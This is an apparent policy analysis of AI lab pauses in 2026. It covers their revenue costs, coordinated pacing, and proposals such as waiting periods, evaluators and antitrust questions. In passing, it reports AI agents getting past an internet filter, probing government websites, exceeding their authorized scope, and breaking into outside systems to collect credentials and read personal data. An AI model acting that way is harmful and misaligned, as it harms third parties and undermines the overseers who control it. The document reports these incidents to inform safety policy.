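OpenAI halted more work in late September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November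 that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, so the pause lasted at most about seven and a half weeks.

In the same period OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorized scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 75 days after the first Astra. Its customers waited about as long for an upgrade as they had between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out eleven weeks apart.

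Skipping a version still cost OpenAI whatever sales GPT-6.1 would have added between its planned October release and 17 November, a period of 17 to 47 days. If the upgrade had raised revenue by 10%, which is a guess, the lost sales would be about $190 million to $510 million. Even the higher figure is less than 5% of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter.

Investors may have reacted more strongly to the pauses. In September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November the figure was $1.25 trillion. But the earlier figure was only a target, and investors also marked down Anthropic in October, so the pauses may have had little to do with the drop.

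### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In mid-August OpenAI seemed to have become the more cautious of the two leading labs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed down, while Anthropic had concluded that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

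Anthropic had its own incidents, in which four of its models entered outside companies' systems without authorization during exercises that lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The models could reach those systems because a testing environment wrongly had internet access. The Indian Express reports that in one case an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

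Anthropic's next delay was a precaution. The company disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), probably describes the same decision. Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and will wait longer if that work isn't finished, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay.

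Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and it is transferring more than 100 others. Since skilled staff time seems scarcer than money at Anthropic, these transfers may slow its capability work as much as the late start does.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause has had little effect so far, because Anthropic announced it three weeks after releasing Claude Fable 5.2. At the lab's usual interval of about ten weeks, the next model wouldn't be due until the middle of January. The delayed training run will affect sales later still, since a model that starts pre-training in January won't go on sale for months.

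Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only that month, rose 5% on the day the essay was published, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). That is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, built faster with Claude's help, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day.

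Not every rival slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Meta did delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while implying that the industry didn't need a common slowdown. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it risks little revenue by releasing a model late.

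| Step | Trigger | Length | Visible commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | Hugging Face attack; early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | None in sales |
| OpenAI slows Astra's release, 7 August to 3 September | Possible critical cyber capability | At most about four weeks | Fewer customers for its hacking features |
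| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, late September | Agents getting past internet controls | At most seven and a half weeks | – |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Model exceeding its authorized scope in tests | 17 to 47 days until GPT-6.2 | Perhaps $190 million to $510 million |
| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and risky training, summer | Models entering outside systems | Several weeks | None in sales |
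| Anthropic delays pre-training, November to January | Security and alignment work; no incident | At least six weeks | Too early to see |
| Anthropic pauses new frontier releases, 30 November | Weak detection of misuse | Open-ended | Probably none before mid-January |
| Meta delays Muse, disclosed in September | Safety and security concerns | – | – |

In these cases, labs were able to delay releases by a few weeks despite pressure to release. The cases don't show whether a lab could withstand a delay of several months, or whether it would wait without an incident to explain the delay to staff and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their work in the same months, so each had less to lose by waiting.

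### Promises with conditions

The labs had loosened their written promises before this happened. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a similar exception, which allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

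By June Anthropic was willing to support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). In Zvi's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access whether or not other labs did, but the rest of its plan for pacing development had to apply across the industry.

These promises were poor predictors of what the labs did. OpenAI slowed Astra in August without waiting for its rivals, as its framework required, and Anthropic delayed a training run while Google went on releasing models. The conditions still matter for longer delays, because a lab that waits only if its rivals do needs a way to know that they are waiting.

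### What a shared wait changes

A lab that waits alone loses revenue mainly because its rivals keep improving. If those rivals wait too, their next models also arrive later, and the lab's new model loses value more slowly. Suppose rivals cause all of a model's loss of value, and the labs that join the wait account for a share *j* of it. The earlier formula for lost revenue then applies, with 1 − *j* as the share of the decay that continues during the wait. For the hypothetical model with a six-month half-life and lifetime revenue of $2.16 billion, a month's delay costs the following amounts:

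| Who waits | Share of lifetime revenue lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One lab alone | 10.9% | $236 million |
| Labs that cause half of the loss of value | 5.6% | $121 million |
| Labs that cause 80% of it | 2.3% | $49 million |
| Every lab | Interest only | $17 million |

Customers also stay with each lab's current model for longer. A shared delay can therefore cost the labs almost nothing, while their customers wait a month for something better. Amodei (2026) made roughly this argument in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

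A final prize makes the same agreement much more fragile. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the prize is worth $1 trillion and a month's advantage raises a lab's chance of winning by one percentage point. Breaking the agreement is then worth $10 billion, about 40 times what the lab loses in sales by delaying one model. Cooperation also breaks down in the race models as the finish gets close.

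A lab can also hide breaking an agreement to slow down more easily if its goal is to build AGI first. It has to release a model publicly to win its rivals' customers, but it can pursue AGI by keeping to a common release date and quietly using the new model for research in the meantime. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk told Amodei's supporters in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. An agreement that limited releases but not research would remove much of the commercial pressure and leave the race to build AGI unchanged.

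Labs could also make the wait depend on test results. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of this idea, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In one, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. Under that version, OpenAI's finding about Astra in August could have made Anthropic and Google pause too. Instead, Anthropic concluded a week later that it didn't need to pause.

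### Which proposals lengthen testing?

Under Amodei's September plan, companies would first give embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a lab, access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek wider agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

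Embedding outside evaluators in labs could give them much more time without delaying a release, because they can start work while the model is still training. Apollo's three days with Astra would matter less if another outside team had been watching for months. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators' independence is also a concern because, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

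Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, although it can use the model for safety work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

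This wait addresses the race for a prize and adds no days before a sale. It also slows research by less than its length suggests, because the lab goes on using its previous model. If a new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *T* days sets the lab back by

*T* · (1 − 1/*s*) days

If a model speeds research up by 20%, a 14-day wait would delay the lab's research by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 15. If the model doubled the speed, the 90-day wait would delay it by 45 days. The rule would therefore matter more as models took over more of the research, which is the danger Amodei wants it to slow.

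Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while the proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540.

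Other parts of Amodei's proposed law could lengthen testing before release. He wants independent tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and The Decoder reports that he bases this approach on aircraft inspection. An agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. A lab that expected to fail would then gain little by rushing, since failing a test would delay it more than testing carefully.

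Zvi supports these principles but doubts that the rules will constrain the labs. The major labs already test their models before release, so requiring tests may change little unless someone decides what counts as passing. He adds that a company could satisfy a reporting rule on paper, and that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another as its own policy.

The employees' letter of July 2026 adds no testing time, because the employees didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They asked the American government to build the ability to pace automated AI research through international agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, writes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the letter. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

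The White House accord of 29 September is more specific but not binding. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those arrangements may reveal when a lab skips its own tests, but they don't set a minimum time for testing.

The state laws mostly concern disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. The Decoder groups Illinois's SB 315 with those two states' laws as transparency legislation. A lab can publish an honest summary of a one-week test, so a duty to disclose lengthens testing only if the lab would be embarrassed by how little it did. The EU, however, requires labs to report on a powerful model's risks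 before selling it, so an unfinished report can delay a sale.

| Measure | Status | Effect on testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | More time for outsiders, with the same release date |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary, as an experiment | Two weeks before use in capability research; none before sale |
| Amodei's proposed law | Proposal | 60 to 90 days before use in capability research; regulators could block a sale |
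| Employees' letter | Request to government | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No minimum; auditors may notice skipped tests |
| White House review framework | Proposed federal review | Up to 30 days before wider release |
| State transparency legislation | California's in force; New York's from January 2027 | Tests and reports, with the length left to the lab |
| EU risk report | Required before sale | An unfinished report can delay a sale |

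A rule could also limit risk directly. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors, for example less than 1% existential risk a month. This would let a careful lab move faster than a careless one, so it would reward testing, which a fixed wait doesn't. The AI Futures Project admits that this option needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out well. A lab that stayed just under the example limit every month would still reach a total risk of about 11% in a year.

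### Antitrust law and the labs outside

Labs lose so little from a shared wait partly because it suspends competition between them, but that also raises legal problems. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from joint safety tests and information sharing even when these clearly help. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause.

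One remedy is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Congress could also protect particular kinds of cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and favors structured safety talks. That suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption that lets companies agree on a safety test could also help them keep old models profitable for longer.

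A legal waiting period avoids most of this difficulty because the labs don't have to agree on anything. Amodei prefers regulation because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. The American Conservative objects that heavy rules would favor Anthropic and other established labs over newcomers. Lawfare notes that New York's rules, like California's, apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares newcomers but also leaves out small open-weight labs.

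Governments may not want any common limit. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China have since agreed to talk about AI incidents, and IFP recommends using these talks to prepare ways to verify limits on automated research. Some American politicians want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

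How long American labs could wait together without Chinese labs joining them depends on their lead. Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, while Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese labs progress on their own, each month the American labs wait takes a month off that lead. If Chinese labs rely on distilling American models, the wait slows them too.
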